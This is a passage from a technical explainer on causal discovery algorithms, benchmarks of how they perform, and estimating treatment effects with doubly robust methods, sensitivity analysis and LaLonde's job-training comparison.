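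The edge between Y and Z now has an arrowhead at each end. In FCI's output, an arrowhead at a variable means this variable does not affect the one at the other end. So neither Y nor Z affects the other, and a hidden variable must affect both. The full output is X o→ Y ↔ Z ←o W, where a circle means the algorithm cannot determine whether that end has an arrowhead.

| Mark in FCI's output | Meaning |
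|---|---|
| X → Y | X affects Y, directly or through other variables |
| X o→ Y | Y does not affect X; either X affects Y, or a hidden variable affects both, or both of these are true |
| X ↔ Y | Neither affects the other, and a hidden variable affects both |
| X o–o Y | X may affect Y, Y may affect X, and a hidden variable may affect both |

FCI can also rule out a hidden common cause. If an unmeasured variable affected both the crop's growth and the harvest, growth would be a collider between fertiliser and that variable, so holding growth fixed would make fertiliser and harvest dependent. They were independent given growth, so there is no such variable. FCI still assumes faithfulness, and it often leaves more directions undetermined than PC does.

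### Scoring graphs

Greedy Equivalence Search, or GES, gives each candidate graph a score and looks for the best one. A common score is a version of the Bayesian information criterion,

score = log L − (k/2) log n

where L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting model with that graph, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of cases. The second term penalises extra arrows. GES starts with no edges and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score the most. When no addition helps, it removes edges for as long as that raises the score. Equivalent graphs get equal scores, so GES also returns a class of graphs and not a single one. It assumes causal sufficiency and a particular kind of model, usually linear with normally distributed noise. With unlimited data it reaches the same class as PC, but on a real dataset the two may disagree.

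NOTEARS, introduced in 2018, turns the search into an optimisation problem of the kind used to train neural networks. It puts the strength of every possible arrow into a matrix W and adjusts all the entries together. The aim is to predict each variable from its direct causes with as little squared error as possible, using few arrows. To exclude loops, it requires

tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

where d is the number of variables and W∘W is W with each entry squared. The left-hand side adds up the strengths of all routes that lead from a variable back to itself, so it is zero only when there are no loops. *Quantum-enhanced causal discovery for a small number of samples* (2025) contrasts NOTEARS with PC, which does not assume any particular form for the causal relations.

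The squared error makes the result depend on units. Suppose X has a variance of 1, Y has a variance of 4, and their correlation is 0.5. With the arrow X → Y, the total error is 1 for X plus 3 for the variance in Y that X does not predict, which makes 4. With Y → X it is 4 + 0.75 = 4.75, so the method selects X → Y. If X is recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres, its variance becomes 100. The totals become 103 and 79, and the arrow reverses. If the analyst rescales both variables to a variance of 1, the two directions tie. Variances therefore indicate direction only under a further assumption, such as that all noise terms have equal variance in the original units.

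### Asymmetries in the noise

Another family of methods can distinguish between equivalent graphs. LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, assumes that each variable is a linear function of its direct causes plus independent noise, and that the noise does not follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

For example, let X and ε each be 0 or 1 on separate coin flips, and let Y = X + ε. If we predict Y from X, the error is ε minus its average, which is independent of X. If we instead predict X from Y, the best linear prediction is Y/2, which is exactly right when Y is 0 or 2 but off by a half when Y is 1. This error is uncorrelated with Y, but its size depends on Y, so only predicting in the true direction, from X to Y, leaves an error that is independent of the predictor.

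If X and ε are normally distributed, the noise is independent in both directions, so the method cannot identify the causal direction. Glymour and colleagues argue that exactly normal variables are rare, since a sum of independent terms is normal only if every term is. But the closer the data are to normal, the harder it is to tell the directions apart. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* (Zhu, Tay and Zhang, 2026) cites an analysis of 693 distributions from psychological studies, of which only 5.5 percent were strictly normal.

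Additive-noise models extend the idea to curved relations, Y = f(X) + ε. The analyst fits the model in both directions and prefers the one in which the remaining noise is independent of the supposed cause. The restriction on how noise enters is essential because if Y could be any function of X and ε, the analyst could find independent noise in both directions.

LiNGAM and additive-noise models do not need faithfulness. In the exercise example, LiNGAM could recover all three arrows if the noise were clearly non-normal. But the standard versions assume causal sufficiency.

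### Networks trained on simulated graphs

*DAG-FM* (2026) describes the newest approach, which treats causal discovery as a prediction task. Researchers write a program that generates random structural causal models and produces a dataset from each. They then train a neural network to predict each model's graph from its dataset. Given a new dataset, the trained network outputs a graph, or probabilities for different graphs, without running a separate search.

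The network's assumptions come from the program that generates the causal models it is trained on. If the program produces only linear relations, the network is never trained on any others. Training also cannot distinguish a chain from other graphs that fit the data equally well. Suppose X → Z → Y and X ← Z → Y both fit equally well, and the program generates such data from the first graph twice as often as from the second. A perfectly trained network will then rate the first graph twice as probable, regardless of how the real variables are related.

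*DCD-PFN* (2026) states that learning the full graph directly often comes with no guarantee of identifiability, meaning that the data determine a single graph. Its network first predicts each variable's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects, then builds the graph from these blankets. In *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (2025), a related method did best on simulated data but slightly worse than the PC algorithm on a physical system with a known graph.

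### Hidden traits in a personality questionnaire

Sometimes researchers are most interested in the hidden variables. A Big Five questionnaire measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, but the data record only how far people agree with statements such as "I am the life of the party".

Latent-variable methods look for patterns that hidden variables leave in the correlations. Suppose extraversion affects four answers with strengths 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, nothing else connects them, and every variable has a variance of 1. The correlation between any two answers is then the product of their strengths:

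| | Third answer | Fourth answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Second answer | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The diagonal products are equal (0.63 × 0.48 = 0.54 × 0.56), so the table has rank 1. This means a single variable can account for all the correlations between the first pair of answers and the second. If two hidden traits linked the pairs, the products would usually differ. No independence test could show this, because extraversion is not measured and so cannot be held fixed.

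*A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm called RLCD, which is based on this idea. RLCD first uses PC's edge-removal steps to find groups of closely connected variables, then searches each group for low ranks and adds hidden variables that explain them. It assumes linear relations, a version of faithfulness for ranks, and enough measured variables around each hidden one.

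*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma et al., 2026) uses an analysis of a Big Five personality questionnaire as its main example. The data are answers from nearly 20,000 people to 50 statements, ten for each trait. One method, RLCD, found the class of graphs consistent with the data, and a second method, GIN, used non-normal noise to direct arrows between the hidden variables.

In the graph, most answers about a given trait cluster around a shared hidden variable. Dong and colleagues read one path as running from conscientiousness through agreeableness to extraversion. Some arrows join answers directly, such as one from "I have difficulty understanding abstract ideas" to "I am not interested in abstract ideas". That direction is plausible, but so is the reverse, since people uninterested in abstract ideas get little practice with them.

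The algorithm did not label the hidden variables. Zheng and colleagues warn that a hidden variable might match a known trait, mix several groups of questions, reflect a style of answering, or be a product of the method's assumptions. They report that experts have validated the graph, but they still treat individual arrows as hypotheses. Their software lets language models guide a user through such an analysis but does not let them supply edges, which some other methods allow.

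### How the analyst's choices change the graph

Dong and colleagues found no hidden variable for neuroticism. They suggest that one statement, "I often feel blue", may have captured the trait so well that none was needed. But *Score-based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Linear Causal Models* (2025) analysed the same questionnaire using only the first five statements for each trait, which leaves out "I often feel blue", and did find a hidden variable for neuroticism. It also used a different algorithm, so either change could explain the different result. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (2024) assumed five hidden traits from the start and labelled them afterwards, so it could not have found only four.

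Preprocessing can also affect the result. The questionnaire codes answers from 1 for "disagree" to 5 for "agree", but only the order of the numbers matters. In *Permutation-Based Rank Test in the Presence of Discretization*, Dong, Ng and colleagues (2025) point out that a scale of 1, 2 and 3 could just as well be 1, 2 and 2.1. In one of their examples, the table produced by the underlying variables has rank 1, but the table produced by the coded versions has rank 3, even with unlimited data. An algorithm that treated the distances between codes as meaningful could therefore infer too many hidden variables.

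The choice of independence test can determine whether an edge stays in the graph. *A Sample Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2025) ran PC on three of the statements: "I worry about things", "I often feel blue" and "I seldom feel blue". With two standard tests, PC kept an edge between the first and third statements. With two tests designed for coarse answers, PC removed that edge because the first and third tested as independent given the second. Large samples make this problem worse. With 20,000 people, a correlation of 0.014 is significant at the 5 percent level, so even a slight distortion from coarse answers can keep an edge in the graph.

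The analyst also chooses the significance threshold, and a lower one usually gives fewer edges. Fifty statements make 1,225 pairs, so if no two answers were related, a threshold of 5 percent would still leave about 61 edges after PC's first round of tests, and a threshold of 0.1 percent would leave about one. But the lower threshold would also remove more of the weak but real edges. Zhu and colleagues describe simulations in which PC got worse at directing edges when the sample grew to 400, possibly because it was keeping more false edges. They repeat the advice to lower the threshold as the sample grows. When testing RLCD on simulated data, Dong and colleagues used whichever of four thresholds worked best for each method, which is possible only when the true graph is known.

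Finally, the PC algorithm cannot add hidden variables to the graph, so if it ran on all 50 answers, it would have to account for every correlation with arrows between the answers. The original version can also give a different graph if someone reorders the dataset's columns, which a later version, PC-stable, corrects.

Glymour and colleagues recommend running the algorithm repeatedly on random resamples of the data and distrusting the output if the graphs vary widely. They add that a stable graph can still be wrong. Every resample of the questionnaire data would contain the same coarse answers, so an edge created only by the coarse scale could appear every time.

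## How causal discovery performs where the true causes are known

A graph can be stable across resamples and still be wrong, so users of causal discovery need other evidence that it works. Statisticians have proved limits on what any method can guarantee, and researchers have tested the methods on systems whose causes they know.

### Why no sample size is large enough

Someone planning a drug trial can calculate how many patients it needs to keep the risk of a wrong conclusion below a chosen level. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) proved in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* that no such calculation is possible for observational data with possible hidden confounders if faithfulness is the only safeguard.

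In their example, X is smoking, Y is disease and Z is an unmeasured common cause. Every variable has a variance of 1:

- X = 0.9Z + noise
- Y = 0.72X − 0.8Z + noise

In this example, smoking strongly raises the risk of disease, but whatever makes people smoke also protects them from it. The correlation between smoking and disease is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0. The faithfulness assumption rules out this exact cancellation, but it allows a protective effect of −0.79 instead of −0.8. The correlation is then 0.009, and a standard test would need about 97,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With −0.799, it would need nearly 10 million. For any sample size, some faithful model with a large effect will look like a model with no effect.

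For any one faithful model, the chance of a wrong conclusion shrinks to zero as the data grow, but how much data is enough depends on the model, which is what the researcher is trying to discover. So no valid confidence interval for the effect is guaranteed to narrow towards the truth. Robins and colleagues show that, for linear models with normal noise, measuring more variables does not help. A similar problem arises even without hidden confounders if the method must also infer which variables come first. A randomised experiment avoids these problems because randomisation deletes the arrow from Z to X.

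This is a worst-case result, and one can object that near-perfect cancellations are rare. Robins and colleagues discuss a Bayesian version of this objection. If an analyst assigns a fixed probability to no confounding and spreads the rest smoothly over the possible effect sizes, models with near-perfect cancellations matter less and less as data accumulate. But if the analyst thinks it very unlikely, relative to the sample size, that confounding is absent, the question can never be settled from the data.

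Another response is to assume the stronger form of faithfulness, which also excludes near cancellations. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) shows that this assumption makes guarantees possible, however small the minimum strength it requires of each dependence. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) derives a guarantee from a related assumption. The usefulness of these guarantees depends on how often such assumptions hold.

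### How often effects nearly cancel

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, generated random graphs and drew the strength of each arrow evenly between −1 and 1. They then checked whether any dependence implied by the graph was weaker than a threshold. These are the results for ten variables, each joined to two others on average, with the sample a standard test would need to detect a correlation at the threshold:

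| Threshold | Sample for an 80% chance of detection | Graphs with a weaker dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 800 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | about 78,000 | about 90% |
| 0.001 | about 7.8 million | about 70% |

Ten variables is a small problem, and the share rises with more variables or more arrows. The shape of the graph matters too, because effects can cancel only where there is more than one route between two variables. Uhler and colleagues prove lower bounds for several shapes. With ten variables and a threshold of 0.01, their formulas give:

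| Shape of the graph | Share with a near-cancellation or very weak effect |
|---|---|
| A tree, with one route between any two variables | at least 9% |
| A ring, with two routes from the first variable to the last | at least 37% |
| One variable affecting another through eight separate intermediaries | over 99.9% |

Some of the weak dependences come from weak arrows, which a researcher might not mind missing. When Uhler and colleagues allowed only strong arrows, the problem shrank greatly for trees but hardly at all for graphs with many parallel routes.

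The percentages overstate how often a whole graph would be wrong, because a graph counts if it has even one weak dependence, and missing that dependence might mean missing only a single edge. The PC algorithm also skips many of the possible tests, although counting only the kinds of test it needs to find edges lowered the percentages only slightly. Real effect sizes may not be spread evenly between −1 and 1. The problem is worse if more of them are close to zero and milder if more are strong.

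### Simulations that give away the answer

Theory of this kind cannot show how often a method fails in practice, so most researchers simulate data from a causal graph they have chosen and measure how much of the graph the method recovers. NOTEARS and similar methods did very well in these tests.

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) that variance tends to increase from cause to effect in typical simulations, because each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise. For example, in a chain X → Y → Z with weights of 1 and noise variances of 1, the three variances are 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance gives their causal order.

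In the usual simulations, an average of more than 94% of directed paths run from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A deliberately crude method called sortnregress sorts the variables by variance and then regresses each one on those before it. It matched the causal discovery algorithm NOTEARS on graphs with up to 50 variables.

They then rescaled every variable to a variance of 1. This does not change the causes, but NOTEARS performed far worse, as one would expect of a method whose answer depends on units. PC does not use the variances, so it gains no advantage from them that rescaling could remove.

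Sorting by variance also worked on simulations with nonlinear relationships. Reisach and colleagues counted the pairs of variables for which a graph gives the wrong effect of an intervention. On one type of graph, sorting by variance produced an average of 7.6 such errors, compared with 59.5 for random sorting. In a real dataset of protein measurements, only 57 percent of paths ran from lower to higher variance, so the method would be of little use there.

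Rescaling leaves some clues to the causal order. In the chain above, the correlation is 0.71 between X and Y and 0.82 between Y and Z, whatever the units. Correlations tend to rise along such chains, so a method could still beat chance by exploiting how researchers usually write simulations.

A broader comparison suggests that success in one kind of simulation is a poor guide to success elsewhere. In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems. Some were random graphs, some imitated processes such as the spread of wildfire smoke into homes, and some used scientific equations. The scores below are for data without interventions. Each score combines the share of a method's arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The baseline puts the variables in random order and regresses each on those before it.

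| Method | Random graphs | Everyday processes | Scientific equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause, a pretrained network | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GIES, a relative of GES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

NOTEARS and LiNGAM did no better than random order on most of these scores, but they drew far fewer false arrows. On the random graphs, correcting the NOTEARS output took about 104 changes on average, against 218 for the random-order output. More data helped only up to a point. On graphs of 30 variables, FoundCause's score rose from 0.43 with 100 rows to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000.

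On 13 real datasets, FoundCause fell to 0.21, and another pretrained network, CDFM, led with 0.39. One possible reason for the drop is that pretrained networks do well on simulations that resemble their training data. Li and colleagues checked this by looking separately at types of simulation that each network's documented training did not cover, and found that the networks lost only a modest part of their advantage. They also point out that nobody has independently verified the published graphs for the real datasets. For example, the well-known protein data cover 11 molecules in human immune cells, and researchers routinely score methods against a graph of 17 arrows. *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (2026) notes that several authors have challenged that graph.

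### Machines built to have known causes

Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, built two computer-controlled machines to get real data with a trustworthy causal graph. One is a wind tunnel with two fans, a hatch and several barometers. The other is a light tunnel in which coloured light passes through two rotating polarisers to a row of sensors. They could draw the graph from physics and, because the computer can set most of the variables, check it with randomised experiments. Where the graph has no arrow, there could still be an effect they don't know about.

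Given 10,000 observations from the light tunnel, GES recovered the strong linear effects of the lamp's colour settings on the sensors, but did poorly with the polarisers and some weak extra lights. UT-IGSP, which also uses data from interventions, had the same difficulties, even though its reported result used the algorithm settings that scored best against the true graph.

The polarisers show how a wrong assumption can hide a strong cause. The amount of light that gets through depends on the squared cosine of the angle between them, so it falls whichever way one of them turns from alignment. If the angles vary evenly in both directions, a straight line fitted to brightness against angle is flat, so GES could miss the effect because its score assumed linear relations. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Additive Models with Optimization and Statistical Guarantees* (2025) used eight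 of the light tunnel's variables to test a method that allows curved relations. The method clearly outperformed its competitors with samples of 200 to 800.

The wind tunnel result is harder to excuse because Gamella and colleagues ran PCMCI+, a method for time series, on the kind of data it is meant for. It missed most of the causal arrows and did about as well as random guessing.

A related field, causal representation learning, tries to recover the underlying variables themselves from raw data such as images. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) tested the field's methods on a simple physical system, and most failed even on a simulated version of it.

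Researchers can also use the machines to test whether a system that forecasts well can predict the effect of an action. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) tested pretrained time-series models this way. In the wind tunnel, the models predicted that a change in the intake fan would have only 0.2 to 0.5 times its true effect on air pressure. Further training raised this to about 0.7, but in the light tunnel the same training led the models to predict effects 1.6 to 2.1 times their true size.

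### Gene networks

Many people hope to use causal discovery in biology, but cells are much more complex than tunnels. Biologists can now turn a gene up or down in thousands of cells and measure the activity of the other genes in each one. *CausalBench* (2022) uses more than 400,000 such measurements to test methods that infer which genes affect which.

Nobody knows the true network, so the benchmark scores methods against the measured effects of interventions. If a method draws an arrow from gene A to gene B, B's activity should differ between cells where A was altered and cells where it was not. Methods score better on one measure when their arrows match strong effects, and worse on another when they leave out real effects. A large difference in B does not prove that the effect is direct, since A might act on B through a third gene.

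Causal methods did not outperform non-causal ones, and methods that used the interventions did not outperform those that ignored them, even though interventions provide information that passive data lack. *CausalBench* contrasts this with results on simulated data, where such methods had looked better.

### Predicting the effect of an untested gene

A drug developer may need only a forecast of what would happen if someone altered a particular gene, not the gene network itself. Researchers have trained neural networks to make such forecasts for genes that nobody has yet altered. An influential one, GEARS, did better than its competitors in *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*. For single genes, those competitors were another neural network, a calculation based on an inferred gene network, and the assumption that nothing changes.

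Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, used tougher comparisons. They tested seven deep-learning models, including five foundation models, which developers train on large collections of cells before adapting them to particular tasks. None beat the simple baselines at predicting the effects of altering one gene or two. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* gives the formula for one of these baselines:

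predicted activity = G W Pᵀ + b

Here G holds a few numbers describing each measured gene, P holds a few for each alteration, W holds weights fitted to past experiments, and b is a constant term. The formula can give a prediction for an untested gene as long as P includes numbers for it.

Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found a simple method that outperformed the best deep-learning models. In *Systema*, a comparison on ten datasets, an even simpler forecast, the average gene activity across all altered cells, did about as well as GEARS and two other networks. When a single gene is altered, this forecast is the same whichever gene it is.

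A forecast that ignores which gene was altered can score well when most alterations share a large effect. Suppose that almost any alteration stresses the cell and raises the activity of 100 genes by one unit, and that each alteration also changes four genes specific to it by one unit. A forecast of the average change gets the stress response right and misses the four specific changes, so its total squared error is about 4. A model that predicts the specific changes perfectly but underestimates the stress response by a quarter has an error of 100 × 0.25² = 6.25. The model scores worse, even though only its predictions could help a researcher choose between genes.

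The choice of measure has therefore become the main point of dispute. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, cites several newer benchmarks designed to find measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". It recommends choosing the measure to suit the intended use. Simple methods remain competitive on a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a familiar stimulus. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports the result in its title for four datasets.

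### The case for using discovery anyway

Causal discovery has had some successes. GES found the strong effects in the light tunnel, and the best methods in Li and colleagues' simulations scored far above random order. Methods can also do well on narrower questions. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) tested whether methods could trace a disturbance in the light tunnel to the variable where it began. When that variable was measured, three methods scored 88, 90 and 100 percent. When it was hidden, the method that had scored 100 percent lost 50 points, while the score of the paper's own method barely changed.

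A graph can also be useful when most of its arrows are wrong, and scores for whole graphs can miss this. Suppose 200 of 20,000 genes affect a trait, and a laboratory can test only 100. Picking at random would find one of the 200 on average. If a discovery method's top 100 included ten of the 200, the laboratory would find ten times as many, even though 90 percent of the suggestions were wrong. The flowering study that Glymour and colleagues describe used estimated effects to rank genes in this way.

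This argument is sound, but it means that a causal method has to outperform plain correlation, which a laboratory could also use to rank genes. Correlation is easier to compute and needs no causal assumptions, and the *CausalBench* results give reason not to assume that causal methods do better. The comparison has to be made in the laboratory's own field, and ultimately by experiment. Some AI agents now choose such experiments themselves.

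### Checking a method against itself

Where experiments are impossible, researchers can at least check a method's results for contradictions. In a self-compatibility check, they run the method on different subsets of the variables and see whether the resulting graphs could all be true together.

The earlier example of a hidden common cause shows how this works. The true graph is

X → Y ← U → Z ← W

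and nobody has measured U. If an analyst runs PC on X, Y and Z alone, it finds that X and Z are independent and returns X → Y ← Z, in which Z affects Y. On Y, Z and W, it finds that Y and W are independent and returns Y → Z ← W, in which Y affects Z. Both cannot be right in a graph without loops. The analyst has learned that some assumption is false, in this case that there are no hidden common causes, without knowing the true graph.

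Agreement is much weaker evidence. In the exercise example, where two effects cancel, PC's results on every pair of variables are compatible with the wrong graph it returns for all three. A method that never drew an arrow would also pass, and so would sorting variables by variance, since the order of any two variables stays the same no matter which others are included.

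## Estimating an effect and testing how easily it could be wrong

After choosing a causal graph and showing that it identifies the estimand, a researcher still has to compute the effect from the data and find out how easily the answer could be wrong. In the hospital example, severity on admission was the only confounder and had two levels, so arithmetic was enough to calculate recovery rates of 70 percent with the drug and 60 percent without it. A real study may adjust for hundreds of variables. Hardly any two patients match on all of them, so researchers use statistical models to estimate outcomes where there are no matching patients to compare.

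### Two ways to adjust, and how to combine them

In outcome regression, the researcher fits a model that uses the treatment and the confounders to predict recovery. The model then predicts every patient's chance of recovery with the drug and without it, and the average difference is the estimated effect. The estimate can be wrong if the model has the wrong shape. For example, if very few severe patients went untreated, the model predicts severe patients' recovery without the drug by extending a line or curve from milder cases.

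Weighting uses a model of the treatment instead. The propensity score, e(Z), is the probability that a patient with characteristics Z takes the drug. Each patient who took it gets a weight of 1/e(Z), and each patient who did not gets 1/(1 − e(Z)). One in five of the hospital's mild cases took the drug, so each treated mild case counts as five patients. Four in five severe cases took it, so each treated severe case counts as 1.25. The 90 mild and 200 severe patients who recovered on the drug therefore count as 90 × 5 + 200 × 1.25 = 700 recoveries out of 1,000, which is 70 percent again.

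Augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW, combines the two. Let X = 1 if a patient took the drug and 0 if not, and let m₁(Z) and m₀(Z) be the predicted chances of recovery with and without it. The estimate is the average, over all patients, of

m₁(Z) − m₀(Z) + X(Y − m₁(Z))/e(Z) − (1 − X)(Y − m₀(Z))/(1 − e(Z))

The first two terms are the outcome regression. The other two take the regression's errors on the outcomes in the records and weight them to represent all patients. If the outcome model is right, these errors average zero whatever the weights, so a wrong propensity model does no harm. If the outcome model is wrong but the weights are right, the weighted errors measure how far off the regression is on average, and adding them corrects it. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust. With the hospital's figures:

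| Outcome model | Propensity model | Recovery with drug | Recovery without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes severity | Includes severity | 70% | 60% | +10 points |
| Omits severity | Includes severity | 58 + 12 = 70% | 72 − 12 = 60% | +10 points |
| Includes severity | Omits severity | 70 + 0 = 70% | 60 + 0 = 60% | +10 points |
| Omits severity | Omits severity | 58 + 0 = 58% | 72 + 0 = 72% | −14 points |

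If nobody had recorded severity, both models would have to omit it, and the estimate would be the one in the last row. Although double robustness protects against a model with the wrong functional form, it does not remove the bias from a missing confounder.

### What machine learning adds

Machine learning can fit both models without anyone guessing their shape, even with thousands of variables. But a method that predicts well can still bias the effect estimate. To avoid fitting noise, it usually shrinks weak relationships towards zero, and some of these may reflect confounding that the researcher needs to remove. It may also overfit. An outcome model that fitted every recorded recovery exactly would make no errors on these patients, so the correction in AIPW, which is calculated from those errors, would be zero.

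Double machine learning deals with both problems. It uses formulas like AIPW, whose error depends on the product of the two models' errors. If the propensity scores are about 10 percent too high for everyone and the predicted recovery rates are off by 5 points, the estimated recovery rate is off by only about half a point. It also uses cross-fitting, so that no model makes predictions for patients it was fitted to. The analyst splits the patients into, for example, three groups, fits both models on two of them, applies the models to the third, and repeats this until each group has been held out once.

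A flexible method can estimate the adjusted difference between treated and untreated people very well. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) stresses that this difference is a causal effect only if there is no unmeasured confounding.

### Checking the comparison

The first checks are for overlap and balance. Overlap means patients of every kind had some chance of each treatment. Without it, weighting becomes unreliable, because a treated patient whose estimated chance of treatment (the propensity score) was 0.01 counts as 100 people. Balance means the two groups look alike after adjustment. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) checks for propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9 and for group averages within 0.2 standard deviations of each other.

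They describe a case at Netflix in which overlap mattered. The company wanted to know whether using a new type of entertainment made members more likely to keep subscribing. Early adopters differed from other members, most of whom had almost no chance of adopting early. When the analysis dropped members with extreme propensity scores, the estimate was a quarter of what a plain linear regression had given. Dropping members changes the estimand, because the result applies only to those who might plausibly have either adopted early or not. Balancing the groups on recorded variables is also no evidence that they are balanced on unrecorded ones.

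Another check is to estimate the drug's effect on an outcome it could not have changed, such as a patient's health a year before taking it. This is called a placebo outcome, or negative control. If the analysis finds an effect, the groups differ in some way other than the drug. Finding no effect is reassuring only to the extent that the same confounders affect both the placebo outcome and the real one. For example, frailty might affect recovery from pneumonia but have little to do with last year's hay fever, so a check using hay fever could miss confounding by frailty.

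Placebo treatments come in two forms. One, common in causal software, randomly shuffles the treatment column and reruns the analysis, which should then find no effect. This catches some coding errors and methods that produce effects from noise, but it cannot detect confounding. The hospital's misleading estimate of −14 points would pass, because shuffling also breaks the link between severity and treatment. Adding a column of random numbers as an extra "confounder" cannot detect confounding either.

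The other form uses a real exposure that should have the same confounding as the exposure being studied, but not its effect. *The association of herpes zoster and influenza vaccinations*, a British study of dementia, repeated its analysis of the shingles vaccine with the flu vaccine. People who accept one vaccine tend to accept others, and may be healthier in general. If only the shingles vaccine were associated with less dementia, general good health would be a poor explanation for the association. If both vaccines were, the result would be ambiguous, since the flu vaccine might also protect against dementia.

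Researchers also re-estimate the effect under alternative specifications, such as different sets of confounders, models or cutoffs. If the estimate varies widely, it depends on choices that the data do not determine. A stable estimate means those choices matter little, but every specification may still omit the same confounder.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

A sensitivity analysis takes for granted that something is missing and asks how much it could matter. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a limit that holds for any number of hidden confounders of any kind. Let R₁ be the largest ratio by which any level of the confounder is more common in one treatment group than in the other, and let R₂ be the largest ratio by which the confounder changes the risk of the outcome. Both are measured after adjusting for the known confounders.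 The confounder can change the observed risk ratio by at most a factor of

B = R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1)

The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding (2017) introduced in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, is the value that R₁ and R₂ would both need for B to equal the whole observed risk ratio, RR. Setting R₁ = R₂ = E and solving gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio below 1, one first takes its inverse. The hospital's adjusted risk ratio is 0.70/0.60 = 1.17, so E = 1.17 + √(1.17 × 0.17) ≈ 1.61. To explain away the result, a hidden confounder would need risk ratios of at least 1.61 with both treatment and recovery, or a higher ratio with one if its ratio with the other were lower. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 1.05 to 1.29, and a confounder with ratios of about 1.29 could lower the bottom of that interval to 1.

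We can judge how strong a hidden confounder would have to be by comparing it with severity. Mild cases were four times as common among untreated patients as among treated ones, and up to twice as likely to recover as severe cases. A hidden confounder much weaker than severity could therefore be enough, so the hospital should not be confident about the drug.

VanderWeele and Ding apply the method to studies of breastfeeding. Infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infection as those fed only breast milk, which gives an E-value of about 7.3. The study had not adjusted for smoking. If smoking raised the risk of death fourfold and were twice as common among mothers who used formula, B would be 1.6 and the risk ratio would still be at least 2.4. Breastfed children also had less leukaemia, with a risk ratio of 0.80. That association was highly statistically significant,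 but its E-value is only 1.8.

An E-value describes the worst case. A trait with both ratios at 1.61 would account for the hospital's whole result if all treated patients and 62 percent of untreated ones had it. If 16 percent of treated patients and 10 percent of untreated ones had it, adjusting for it would lower the risk ratio only from 1.17 to 1.13. The E-value also depends on whether the outcome is recovery or failure to recover. For failure to recover, the same data give a risk ratio of 0.40/0.30 = 1.33 and an E-value of 2.0, so a fixed cutoff for a "good" E-value makes little sense. An E-value of 2.5 is more reassuring in a study that has already adjusted for income, education and occupation than in one that has adjusted for education alone. A high E-value also doesn't rule out errors from mismeasured outcomes, missing data or biased patient selection.

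Other measures include the robustness value, which *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* presents alongside the E-value, and the limits for yes-or-no outcomes in *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021), which can be tighter than Ding and VanderWeele's. None of these measures can show whether the hidden confounder exists.

### LaLonde's job-training study

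The most direct test of an observational method is to use it on a question that a randomised trial has already answered. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with the National Supported Work programme, which gave people with very poor job prospects up to a year of training. The organisers had assigned people to the programme or a control group at random. LaLonde kept the trainees, replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, known as the PSID and the CPS, and checked whether the standard methods of the time still gave the right answer. For men, the estimated effects on yearly earnings were:

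| Method | Randomised controls | PSID | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Adjusted for age, education and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Difference-in-differences | $847 | $425 | $1,714 |
| Adjusted for all available variables | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

The choice of method hardly changed the estimated effect when the controls were randomised, but with the survey controls it could turn a large estimated loss into a gain, and tests of how well each model fitted the data gave little help in choosing. The groups already differed greatly before the programme, when the men in the trial earned about $3,000 a year, compared with $14,000 in the CPS group and $19,000 in the PSID group.

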